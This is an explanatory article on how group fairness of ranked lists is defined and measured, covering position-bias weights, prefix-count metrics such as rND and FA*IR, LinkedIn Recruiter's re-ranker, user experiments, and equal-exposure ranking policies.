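# Representational parity in rankings: how group fairness of a ranked list is defined and measured

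## What a ranking distributes, and what representational parity asks

Representational parity is a fairness requirement for ranked lists. It holds when a group's share of the top ranks, or of the visibility those ranks bring, matches a target share. If the target for women is 40% of the first ten places in a recruiter's search results, a list with four women in those places passes by one way of counting. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search engines, have defined the requirement in several ways since 2016, and the same list can pass under one definition and fail under another.

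A ranking starts from a query, such as "software engineer", and a set of items that might answer it, such as web pages, products or people. Recommender systems work similarly, with a user's history in place of the query. The system estimates each item's relevance, meaning how well it answers the query or suits the user, then sorts the items. The usual sorting rule, the Probability Ranking Principle, puts them in decreasing order of their probability of being relevant to the person who asked. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. Its main problem is that it considers each document independently, although a second article with the same news may be worth little to someone who has read the first. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* adds that the principle's guarantee covers a single query, not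 average performance over many.

Within those limits, sorting items by their probability of relevance makes the list as useful as possible. Suppose each rank has a weight that falls as one goes down the list, and the usefulness of the list is the sum, over all items, of the weight times the probability of relevance. If an item is ranked above one that is more likely to be relevant, swapping them raises the sum, because the larger probability then gets the larger weight. Repeating this until no such pair is left puts the list in sorted order. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) states the result in this form and objects that the sum counts only the benefit to the searcher. That did no harm when the items were library books, but job applicants, landlords and writers have a stake in where they are ranked.

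### What a rank is worth

Rank matters because people look mostly at the top of a list, a tendency known as position bias. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked searchers' eye movements, compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments, and concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite estimates that the first Google result draws about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely persists when the results are reversed, so the quality of the top items can't fully explain it. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) suggests that users favour high ranks because they understand that rank carries information about relevance. Under either explanation, an applicant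 at rank 40 gets little attention.

Measuring visibility requires a position weight, a number for how much visibility each rank brings. Most work uses one of two formulas. The logarithmic weight of rank k is 1/log₂(k+1). It comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard score for search quality, and its early users had no better theoretical reason for it than its smooth decline. The geometric weight, γ(1−γ)^(k−1), is the probability that a reader stops exactly at rank k if they start at the top and, after each item, stop with a fixed probability γ. The values below are scaled so that the first rank is 1 in every column, which makes the shapes comparable.

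| Rank | Logarithmic | Geometric, γ = 0.1 | Geometric, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Without the rescaling, γ = 0.3 gives 0.30, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. Small variations are common. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) lists a logarithmic version that gives ranks 1 and 2 the same weight. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) rescales its weights to sum to 1, so that each is a fraction of all the attention on the page.

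The logarithmic curve is hard to defend as a description of how people pay attention. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that on a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight together more weight than the first. The geometric curve avoids this, but its weights depend heavily on the choice of γ. In the table, one geometric column is above the logarithmic value at rank 10 and the other is far below it. Attention also depends on page layout. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) reports that established assumptions about web search fail for carousels, the rows of items common on streaming sites.

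Exposure and attention are worth distinguishing, though papers often use the terms interchangeably. Exposure is the total or average position weight that an item or group receives, with the weights fixed in advance. Attention is what users actually give to each position, whether measured or modelled.

### From yes/no decisions to ordered lists

Representational parity builds on an older idea about decisions with two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when members of a protected group (the group whose treatment is in question, often defined by sex, race or age) have the same chance of the good outcome as everyone else. If 300 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to the group and the bank approves 200 loans, parity holds when 60 go to the group and 140 to the other 700 applicants, a 20% approval rate for each. This calculation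 ignores merit, and Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, raise the standard objection that parity in hiring requires a set proportion of women even when few of the women in the pool are well qualified.

Statistical parity is a form of group fairness, which compares groups as wholes. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. In the version that Pitoura and colleagues describe, two people's outcomes must differ no more than the people themselves do, by an agreed measure of distance for the task. Group and individual fairness can conflict, because a bank that needs to approve one more applicant from the protected group may have to pass over a slightly stronger one from outside it. Ranking makes individual fairness hard to achieve even within one group, because two equally good candidates cannot share first place,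 and under logarithmic weights the one in second place gets 37% less exposure.

Statistical parity is harder to apply to a ranking because a ranking doesn't divide people into winners and losers. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, observe that outcomes in a ranking are relative: a place in the top 5 is at least as good as one in the top 10, which is at least as good as one in the top 20. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (2018) describes an adaptation in which an auditor picks a cut-off k and treats the first k positions, the prefix, as the winners. This method ignores the order within the prefix, and its verdict depends on k.

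Yang and Stoyanovich give an example of ten people ranked by income, with women at ranks 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10. Women make up 50% of the whole list, but 100% of the top 1, 25% of the top 4 and 40% of the top 5. When positions are weighted by exposure, women hold 50.5% of the total under the logarithmic formula and 44% under the geometric formula with γ = 0.3. The same list can therefore meet a 50% target, narrowly miss it or badly miss it, depending on the cutoff or weighting formula.

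Representational parity can refer to a group's share of a prefix or its share of exposure. Its share of a prefix is the number of group members in the first k positions divided by k. Its share of exposure is the sum of the group's position weights divided by the sum of everyone's. Sapiezynski and colleagues use both meanings in one paper. They treat the term as a synonym for group fairness in rankings and describe it as a duty to assign a certain fraction of top ranks to the protected or minority class, but their test compares shares of attention.

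Many other authors call the idea statistical or demographic parity, but they disagree about the target. Yang and Stoyanovich want the group's share near the top to match its share of the whole list. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers* (2019), an audit of image results for four occupations, takes demographic parity to mean equal numbers of men and women. If a list of nurses is 90% female, an evenly split first page meets the audit's definition but not Yang and Stoyanovich's.

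None of these versions takes relevance into account, so a ranker could satisfy them by promoting the least suitable members of the group. Raj and Ekstrand therefore warn against optimising such measures in isolation. They also see an advantage in ignoring relevance, because a parity measure still works when relevance data is missing and can expose a skew in that data when it is available.

### Opportunity, and a picture of the world

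There are two different reasons to want parity. One is that rankings distribute opportunity. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who issue the query would find that applicant relevant. The Probability Ranking Principle puts the men in the first three places. Under logarithmic weights, the men then average 0.71 in exposure and the women 0.39. The paper gives the women's loss as 30%, which is roughly the absolute gap between those averages; relative to the men's exposure, the loss is 45%. This gap results from a difference of only 0.03 in average relevance, which could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced. By the same weights, putting all three women first would make the list only about 1% less useful to employers.

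The example is designed to favor parity, because the gap in relevance is small. With a wide gap, employers would lose more, and the stronger candidates who moved down would have more reason to complain. But the example does show that sorting can turn a negligible difference between groups into a large one without anyone intending it.

The other concern is that a ranking can mislead the person looking at it. Someone who searches for images of a "CEO" may take the results as a rough sample of what chief executives look like, but sorting by relevance does not produce a fair sample. Suppose 70% of searchers find a picture of a man relevant to the query and 30% a picture of a woman. Every picture of a man then ranks above every picture of a woman, and the first page may show no women, even though the searchers' views were mixed. The resulting false belief harms the viewer as well as the group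 in the pictures.

The main evidence on whether image results change beliefs comes from Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, had three online workers label the gender of the people shown, and kept the 45 occupations with clean enough labels. Compared with US labour statistics, the images somewhat under-represented women. An occupation with 50% women would have about 45% women in its images (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). The results also seemed to exaggerate stereotypes, though the statistical support for that was weaker (p = 0.06).

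In the experiment on beliefs, the researchers asked participants what percentage of people in an occupation were women, along with distracting questions about rewards such as prestige. Two weeks later, they showed the same participants a page of images for that occupation, in which they had manipulated the proportion of women, and immediately asked for the percentage again. The second estimate depended mostly on the first (coefficient 0.80). The share of women on the page had a coefficient of 0.07 (standard error 0.024, p < 0.01).

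The effect is real but small. Kay and colleagues summarise it as a shift of about 7%, a figure that *Fairness in Image Search* (2023) repeats. This is the predicted difference, in percentage points, between a page with no women and a page with only women. Going from two women in eight pictures to six would move the estimate by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that years of exposure would have a larger effect, because cultivation theory holds that repeated media portrayals shape what people believe about the world, but they measured only the immediate response. They also varied how many women appeared but not where on the page they appeared, so the experiment provides a reason to care about a group's share of the results but no evidence about position weights.

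But the study also found that participants rated a page more highly when its gender balance matched the stereotype for the job, so a search engine that learns relevance from its users' satisfaction would learn the stereotype too.

More recent counts cover image generators, which produce no ranking but raise the same question of share. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found women in 48% of Ideogram's pictures for gender-balanced occupations and in 3% of DALL·E 3's. Even for occupations in which women hold over 90% of the jobs, fewer than half of DALL·E 3's pictures showed a woman. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave only the occupation's name, though women make up 47% of employed people in the United States. The shortfall in Google's 2013 results looks small next to those of DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. These counts do not update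 the estimate of how pictures affect beliefs.

### Parity and representational harm

Representational parity is only loosely related to representational harm, and a list can have parity and still cause harm. Castillo (2018), in *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking*, lists the sufficient presence of different groups and their proper representation as separate conditions for a fair ranking. He borrows the scholar Kate Crawford's definition of representational harm, which occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". Parity addresses only presence, so a demeaning picture of a woman counts the same as a respectful one.

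Representational parity concerns how much of a ranking a group occupies, so it misses some of the worst cases, where the harm lies in how the group is portrayed. Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, cite Safiya Noble's work on searches such as "black girls", for which Google promoted racist and misogynistic material. When the query names the group, the group can fill every rank, so raising its share would not help. Kay and colleagues found a subtler case, which they call the "sexy construction worker problem". Many of the women in their results for that job were sexualised caricatures and almost certainly not construction workers. Promoting those pictures would bring the page closer to parity. Kay and colleagues therefore treat the number of women shown and how they are shown as two separate adjustments that a search engine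 could make.

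## Counting group members in the top positions (2017–2021)

The first measures of representational parity count the members of a protected group in each prefix of the list (its top k items) and compare the group's share with a target. They use only the order of the list, a group label for each item and the target, with no model of how people look at a page.

Counting this way requires deciding how many prefixes to check. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) illustrates the choice with eight college applicants, four men and four women, of whom the top four get interviews. The four highest scorers are a man (14 points), a man (12), a woman (11) and a man (10). To give women half of the interviews, an admissions officer can replace the man with 10 points with the next woman, who has 8. But the interviews take place in ranked order, and two men still come first. If women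 must have their share of every prefix, as nearly as whole numbers allow, the first woman also has to move up to second place, which changes the order to man, woman, man, woman but doesn't change who gets interviews.

### Adding up the gaps at several cut-offs

Yang and Stoyanovich check the top 10, the top 20, the top 30 and so on, with the group's share of the whole list as the target. Let N be the length of the list, G the number of protected members in it, and g(i) the number of them in the first i positions. Their first measure, the normalised discounted difference or rND, is

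rND = (1/Z) · Σ (1/log₂ i) · |g(i)/i − G/N|, summed over i = 10, 20, 30, …, N.

Each term is the gap between the group's share of the prefix and its share of the list. Dividing by the logarithm of the cut-off gives a gap in the top 10 more weight than the same gap in the top 100. Z is the largest possible sum for a list of that length with that many protected members, so rND ranges from 0, when the shares match at every cut-off, to 1.

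Suppose a list of 30 people contains 15 women, with 2 in the top 10 and 8 in the top 20. The gaps at the three cut-offs are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the discounted sum is 0.3/3.32 + 0.1/4.32 = 0.113. The worst order puts all the women at one end of the list, which gives 0.5/3.32 + 0.25/4.32 = 0.208. The list's rND is therefore 0.113/0.208 = 0.54.

The second measure, rKL, keeps the cut-offs and the discount but replaces the absolute gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a is the group's share of the prefix and b its share of the list, the divergence is a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b)). The example list has an rKL of 0.26, about half its rND, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap when gaps are small, so moderate gaps count for less. Yang and Stoyanovich introduced rKL mainly because the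 slope of rND changes abruptly at zero, which makes rND awkward to use in algorithms that improve a ranking by following the slope of a score. rKL also extends to more than two groups without modification.

The third measure, rRD, compares the ratio of protected to other members in the prefix, g(i)/(i − g(i)), with the same ratio in the whole list. It gives inconsistent scores when protected members dominate the prefix. If men and women are equally numerous, the target ratio is 1. A top ten with one woman has a ratio of 1/9, which is off by 0.89, but one with nine women has a ratio of 9, which is off by 8. With ten women the denominator is zero, and because the definition sets such fractions to 0, an all-female top ten gets the same score as an all-male one. Yang and Stoyanovich therefore limit rRD to groups that make up at most half of the list and that the ranking puts at a disadvantage.

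The choice between rND and rKL affects how serious a disparity looks. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had collected, first by a program's prediction of whether they would offend again and then by their number of prior arrests. Black defendants, the protected group, made up 51% of the data. The ranking by predicted reoffending had an rND of 0.44 and an rKL of 0.17, while the ranking by arrests had an rND of 0.23 and an rKL of 0.04. The second ranking looks about half as unequal as the first by rND and about a quarter as unequal by rKL. Both measures treat the groups symmetrically, so neither indicates which group was over-represented at the top. That is a serious omission here, because a high place on a list of likely reoffenders is a disadvantage.

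With cut-offs only at every tenth rank, the order within each block of ten does not affect the score. Five women at ranks 1 to 5 count the same as five women at ranks 6 to 10. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021), which applied the three measures to search engines for arguments, added up the gaps at every rank instead. This makes the order within each block count, but the first prefix has only one item, so a group's share there is either 0% or 100%, and no order can match a target of 50% at the rank with the greatest weight. Other researchers later found more faults in these measures by checking them against formal axioms.

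### A statistical test at every prefix

A short prefix with no women in it is weak evidence of anything. If the target is 50%, three tosses of a fair coin would leave women out of the first three places one time in eight. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, built their definition on this point. They imagine a process that fills each position by tossing a biased coin, which picks a protected candidate with probability p, the target share. For a prefix of k positions with x protected members, they compute the probability that the coin would have produced x or fewer:

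F(x; k, p) = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1−p)^(k−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, x,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of k. The prefix fails if this probability is no higher than a significance level α, which they set at 0.1. The ranking passes only if all of its prefixes pass.

With a target of 0.5, the probability of having no protected members in the first three positions is 0.125, so such a ranking passes. The probability of having none in the first four is 0.0625, which fails, so the group needs at least one member by rank 4. One member is enough up to rank 6, where the probability of having at most one is 0.109, but not at rank 7, where it is 0.0625. Repeating the calculation for each k gives a table of minimum counts.

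| Target share | k=1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The minimums are well below the targets. When the target is 50%, a list can pass with three group members in the first ten places, because the test rejects only lists that would rarely occur by chance.

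Zehlike and colleagues tried the test on results from XING, a career site used mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, a search for "economist" returned a woman in first place and then nine men, although women made up 27% of the top 40. A search for "copywriter" returned one woman in the top ten, at rank 7. With a target of 0.4, the test requires at least one member of the minority group in the first five places and at least two in the first nine, so the copywriter list fails at rank 5 and the economist list at rank 9. For "market research analyst", men were the minority, at ranks 2 and 8, and the list passes at 0.4 but not at 0.5.

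The test penalises only under-representation, so a list made up entirely of protected candidates passes at any target. Zehlike and colleagues designed it to reflect a legal principle about groups that receive too little of a benefit. They expect the target to come from a voluntary commitment or a law, such as the Spanish rule that women must make up at least 40% of candidates in larger voting districts. The person who applies the test also has to judge that the original ranking was unfair, since the algorithm cannot establish that.

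Checking every prefix increases the chance of rejecting a list that the coin produced. Each test rejects such a list at most 10% of the time, but a list of ten undergoes ten tests, and at a target of 0.5 it fails at least one of them 12.9% of the time. The standard correction for k independent tests, Šidák's, lowers the level of each to 1 − (1−α)^(1/k). This is too strict here because the prefixes overlap, so a list that passes at rank 9 will probably pass at rank 10. Zehlike and colleagues instead compute the failure rate directly. They divide the list into blocks that end wherever the minimum count rises, which for a target of 0.5 means ranks 1–4, 5–7, 8–9 and so on. They then track the probability of each possible count from block to block, discarding counts below the minimum, and search for the per-test level that makes the overall failure rate 10%. For a target of 0.5, the corrected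 level is 0.031 for a list of 40, 0.021 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. For some short lists with low targets, no suitable level exists.

The correction weakens the requirement at the top of long lists. At a level of 0.0096, the binomial formula allows men to fill all of the first six places and requires only one woman in the first ten. A group with a target of 50% therefore has the least protection in the most visible positions, because the list is 1,000 places long.

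To produce a list that passes, the FA\*IR algorithm sorts protected and other candidates into two queues by score. At each position, it checks the table of minimum counts. If the protected group would fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes the best remaining protected candidate; otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from either queue. Candidates within each group therefore stay in order of score. The algorithm disadvantages only non-protected candidates, by placing them below a less qualified protected candidate or leaving them out in favour of one. Zehlike and colleagues prove that, given the minimum counts, the algorithm keeps the largest such gap in qualifications as small as possible, first for people left off the list and then for people on it.

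One experiment used records of about 18,000 defendants scored by COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, and selected the 1,000 least likely to reoffend, as if for pardons. African Americans made up 51% of the pool but only 25% of the 1,000 when selection was by score alone. FA\*IR with a target of 0.5 raised their share to 46%. The list's quality, measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain (where 1 is perfect), was still 0.986. But that measure depends mostly on the first few places and reflects little of the effect on individuals further down, one of whom dropped 319 places.

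An older method from Feldman and colleagues gives each protected candidate the score of the person at the same percentile of the other group. On the COMPAS data, it raised the African American share to 51%, with a quality of 0.978 and a worst drop of 393 places. FA\*IR did not always do better. On US college admission test scores, its worst drop was 365 places, against 241 for the older method, with nearly the same share of women. The two methods differ most when a protected group is already doing well. Women made up 19% of the COMPAS pool and 28% of the 1,000 people with the best scores. FA\*IR with a target of 0.2 left their share at 28%, while the older method cut it to 19%.

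Running the test separately for each group can fail when several groups are protected. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, give the example of a credit ranking in which young white and old Black applicants are both protected, with targets of 0.3 each. Tested separately, each group needs one member by rank 7, so both compete for the same place. If a young white applicant gets it, the first old Black applicant, who counts as non-protected in the test for young white applicants, ends up lower than under the original scores. Merging the groups under a joint target of 0.6 also fails if the scores are biased more strongly against the young, because old Black applicants then fill most of the quota and the first young white applicant appears at rank 9.

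They replace the coin with a die that has one side per group, with each side's probability set to that group's target. A prefix passes if the probability that every protected group would have at most its observed count is higher than α. In the credit example, the chance that neither group appears in the first three places is 0.4³, or 0.064, so at least one of them must have a member there. Either group can meet this requirement, and the choice changes what later prefixes require, so the minimum counts form a tree instead of a single row. The groups can also be combinations of traits, such as young Black applicants, who may face more bias than either trait alone would produce.

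### Bounds from above and below

FA\*IR calculates its minimum counts from a target and a significance level. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, let the user set the counts directly, and allow maximums as well as minimums. For every prefix k and every property ℓ, such as being a woman or being over 50, the user chooses a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and the list must satisfy

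L(k, ℓ) ≤ number of items with property ℓ in the first k positions ≤ U(k, ℓ).

The ranker returns the list with the highest value among those that satisfy all the bounds. A list's value is the sum of what each item contributes at its position. FA\*IR's minimum counts can serve as the lower bounds L, with no upper bounds U. When every item belongs to only one group, a maximum for one group also sets a minimum for the others combined. For example, if at most two of the first four people can be men, at least two must be women.

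Celis and colleagues prefer fixed bounds to the usual way of diversifying search results, which gives an item a bonus for being unlike those above it. If one group's items have much higher scores than the rest, they can outweigh the bonus and take all the top positions. A fixed bound holds however large the gap in scores, so it can make the ranking much less relevant when the gap reflects real differences in relevance.

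Overlapping properties make the best list much harder to compute. When each item has one property, an efficient algorithm finds it. When items can have three or more, even deciding whether any list satisfies the bounds is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation for cases with only upper bounds and enough suitable items to choose from. If no item has more than three properties, the resulting list is guaranteed at least a fifth of the best possible value, but it may contain up to twice as many items with a property as the limit allows, so a limit of 30 could let in 60. They expect better results on real data, but the guarantee is weak for anyone who wants to balance sex, race and age at once.

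### The LinkedIn deployment

LinkedIn used a counting rule in LinkedIn Recruiter, which companies use to search its members for people to hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the system. For each search, the target is the gender distribution among all members who match the recruiter's criteria. If 30% of the matching members are women, women should make up about 30% of every prefix. This choice of target later drew criticism.

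Their simplest measure is skew@k, the natural logarithm of a group's share of the first k results divided by its target share. A skew of 0 means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. The logarithm puts half the target and twice the target equally far from 0. In their example, men make up 40% of qualified candidates but 20 of the top 100, so the ratio is 0.5 and the skew is −0.69. The paper prints −0.3, which is the base-10 value. Its other skew figures may also be in base 10, so converting them back into percentages is risky. Each group has its own skew, and Geyik and colleagues report the lowest, called MinSkew, which belongs to the group with the smallest share relative to its target.

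For a score that covers the whole list, they adapted rKL into the normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL:

NDKL = (1/Z) · Σ (1/log₂(i+1)) · KL(i), summed over i = 1, 2, …, N.

KL(i) is the divergence between the groups' shares of the first i results and their target shares, and Z is the sum of the weights, so NDKL is a weighted average of KL(i) over all prefixes. Unlike rKL, it includes every rank and can be used with any target. Neither measure shows which group is favoured, which is one reason to report MinSkew alongside NDKL.

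For every k, the re-ranker requires the first k positions to contain at least p·k members of a group with target p, rounded down, and at most p·k, rounded up. For a target of 0.5, the minimums over the first ten ranks are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, considerably stricter than those of FA\*IR. If any groups are about to fall below their minimums at a given position, the greedy algorithm takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum. This can fail with four or more groups, because two groups may need the same position to meet their minimums. Geyik and colleagues also present an algorithm that provably avoids this failure, but they deployed the greedy one, which was simpler, kept more of the original ranking quality in simulations, and does not fail with up to three groups.

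LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, and a randomly chosen half of them saw re-ranked results. The share of searches in which no gender fell below its minimum at any prefix rose from 33% to 95%. The average MinSkew over the top 100 went from −0.259 to −0.011. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates answered favourably each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant (p > 0.5). LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users worldwide.

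The improvement in representation was close to guaranteed, because the algorithm enforces the same rule that the test measured. The message results are more informative because they suggest that recruiters found the re-ranked candidates about as useful as before. But Geyik and colleagues report only total messages, not how many went to women, so the test doesn't show whether women heard from more recruiters.

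### Whether people choose differently

Two experiments from the same period examined how people respond to a more balanced list. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, varied the gender mix of candidates. For each of 14 professions, they wrote eight fictional profiles with similar education and experience. They randomly assigned male and female names and pronouns so that 25%, 50% or 75% of each slate was female, and shuffled the order so that rank would not skew the choices. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose four of the eight to recommend to a friend, in order of preference. Each combination of profession and gender mix had 100 participants. If gender made no difference, half of all choices from a balanced slate would be women, and only about 1.4% of participants would choose four women.

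For ten of the professions, choices from the balanced slates were statistically indistinguishable from this pattern. These included plumbers, who are 3.5% female in the United States, and orthopaedic surgeons, who are 5.3% female. In the other four, participants favoured women as obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% of choices) and nannies (58%), and men as urologists (women received 47% of choices) and dermatologists (45%). Sixteen participants chose four female obstetrician-gynaecologists. The preferences for female obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies persisted when women made up a quarter or three quarters of the slate. The findings for urologists and dermatologists are less secure because they would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 14 professions. With only 100 participants per slate, the experiment could also have missed small biases in the other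 ten professions.

For most jobs, people chose men and women roughly in proportion to how many of each they saw. This supports the idea that representation on a shortlist matters, at least when the candidates are equally qualified and the chooser looks at all of them.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested the effect of rank itself, using LinkedIn's greedy re-ranker. They took three lists of ten real workers from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women. The researchers looked for lists with most of the women in the lower half, so that fair re-ranking could move women up. They recruited 1,079 people on Mechanical Turk to act as employers. Each chose four workers, in order of preference, for each of three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. Some saw TaskRabbit's own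 order, some a random order, and some a fair order with a target of 42% women, the share of women on the site. The fair order put the women at ranks 2, 4 and 6. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First only | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |
| Moving | All four | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
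| Event staffing | First only | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | First only | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order had a large effect on who was the first choice but a small effect on who was among the four. Women's share of first choices, which matters most when an employer hires one person, rose by between 7 and 17 percentage points, but only to about 28%, slightly below their 30% share of the list. The random order alone produced more than half of this gain in every job, so more of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order than from using the fair order in its place.

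The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates. In one of the three lists, the women's profiles were about as good as or better than the men's. Women already received between 41% and 49% of the four choices under TaskRabbit's order, and re-ranking changed little. In another list, the men and women had similar profiles but all three women were at the bottom, and re-ranking raised women's share of the choices for moving jobs from 12% to 22%. In the third, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and re-ranking raised their share for moving jobs by only 2 percentage points.

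Sühr and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 longer explanations that participants gave for their choices. About one in eight said they had tried to balance men and women themselves, which may be why re-ranking had little effect when choices were already even.

Crowdworkers paid 85 cents for a simulated hiring task of about six minutes may not behave like recruiters. The page also showed all ten candidates without scrolling, so the experiment probably understates the effect of rank on a real site. With those reservations, the experiment is evidence that moving a group up a list changes outcomes even when the list contains the same people.

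### Equal counts, unequal visibility

That evidence creates a problem for the counting rules, because two rankings can satisfy the same minimum counts and give a group very different amounts of exposure. With a target of 0.5, for example, a list of ten with women only at ranks 1, 2 and 3 meets the FA\*IR minimums, and so does one with women only at ranks 4, 7 and 9, the lowest ranks the minimums allow. Under logarithmic weights, women hold 47% of the exposure in the first list and 23% in the second. Under geometric weights with γ = 0.3, the shares are 68% and 16%.

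Zehlike and colleagues suggest a graded version of their test, which scores a ranking by the highest significance level at which it still passes. Before any correction for repeated testing, the first list scores 0.17 and the second 0.11. The score puts the lists in the right order but shows little of the difference between them, because it depends only on each list's worst prefix. For the first list, that prefix is the whole top ten, where three women is a low count whatever their positions.

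A stricter rule narrows the gap but does not close it. At a target of 0.5, LinkedIn's two-sided rule requires one man and one woman in each successive pair of ranks, but either may come first. Women have 55% of the exposure in the top ten under logarithmic weights if they come first in every pair and 45% if they come second. Under the geometric weights, the figures are 59% and 41%. The greedy algorithm gives the earlier place to whoever has the higher score, so if men consistently score slightly higher, women come second in every pair on every search, even though the counts match the target.

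## Equal exposure between groups (2018)

A counting rule can leave women second in every pair because it doesn't add up the exposure each position provides. In 2018, Singh and Joachims proposed requiring groups to have equal average exposure. They also let the order vary between searches, so that a woman comes first in some lists and a man in others. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on auditing hiring software, credits them with arguing that a ranking's fairness should be judged by exposure, not selection.

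### The definition

The definition applies to a ranking policy, a rule that can return different orders for the same query, each with a set probability. Let P(i, j) be the probability that the policy puts item i at rank j, and v(j) the position weight of rank j. The exposure of an item is the weight it receives on average:

Exposure(i) = Σ P(i, j) · v(j), summed over all ranks j.

Under logarithmic weights, an applicant who comes first in half of the lists and fourth in the other half has an exposure of (1 + 0.43)/2, or about 0.72. The exposure of a group G is the average over its members:

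Exposure(G) = (1/|G|) · Σ Exposure(i), summed over all items i in G.

The demographic parity constraint requires the two groups to have equal average exposure, Exposure(G₀) = Exposure(G₁), regardless of the candidates' relevance. This is a form of representational parity, because each group's share of the total exposure then equals its share of the candidates.

A ranker that always returns the same order can rarely meet the constraint exactly. With six applicants, three from each group, the logarithmic weights add up to 3.30, so each group needs 1.65. But the group with first place gets 1.74 even if its other two members come last. The closest any single order comes to parity is an average exposure of 0.58 for one group and 0.52 for the other.

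Longer lists allow the groups' average exposures to match more closely, but near-equal exposure does not guarantee equal shares of the top positions. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues give an example that ranks one man first, then four women, then three more men. The men's average exposure is 1.66 and the women's is 1.62 (the survey uses base-10 logarithms, which make every weight larger by the same factor). If only the first four candidates get interviews, three are women and one is a man.

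### Finding the most useful policy

Shuffling the whole list satisfies parity, since everyone has the same chance of every rank, but it ignores the ranker's relevance estimates. Singh and Joachims instead look for the policy most useful to searchers among those that satisfy the constraint.

Searching through policies directly is infeasible because a policy assigns a probability to every possible order, and 25 items have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders. But exposure and usefulness depend only on how often each item appears at each rank, so the search can instead use a table of these probabilities, which has 625 entries for 25 items. Each item's row must sum to 1 because the item has to appear somewhere, and each rank's column must sum to 1 because every rank holds one item.

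The first step is to choose the best table. If u(i) is the relevance of item i, the aim is to maximise

Σ u(i) · P(i, j) · v(j), summed over all items i and ranks j,

while keeping the row and column sums at 1 and satisfying the parity constraint, which in this notation is

Σ f(i) · P(i, j) · v(j) = 0, summed over all items i and ranks j,

where f(i) is 1/|G₀| for members of the first group and −1/|G₁| for members of the second. All these expressions are sums of unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. This makes the problem a linear program, a type that standard software solves efficiently. With more than two groups, the ranker can include one such constraint for each pair.

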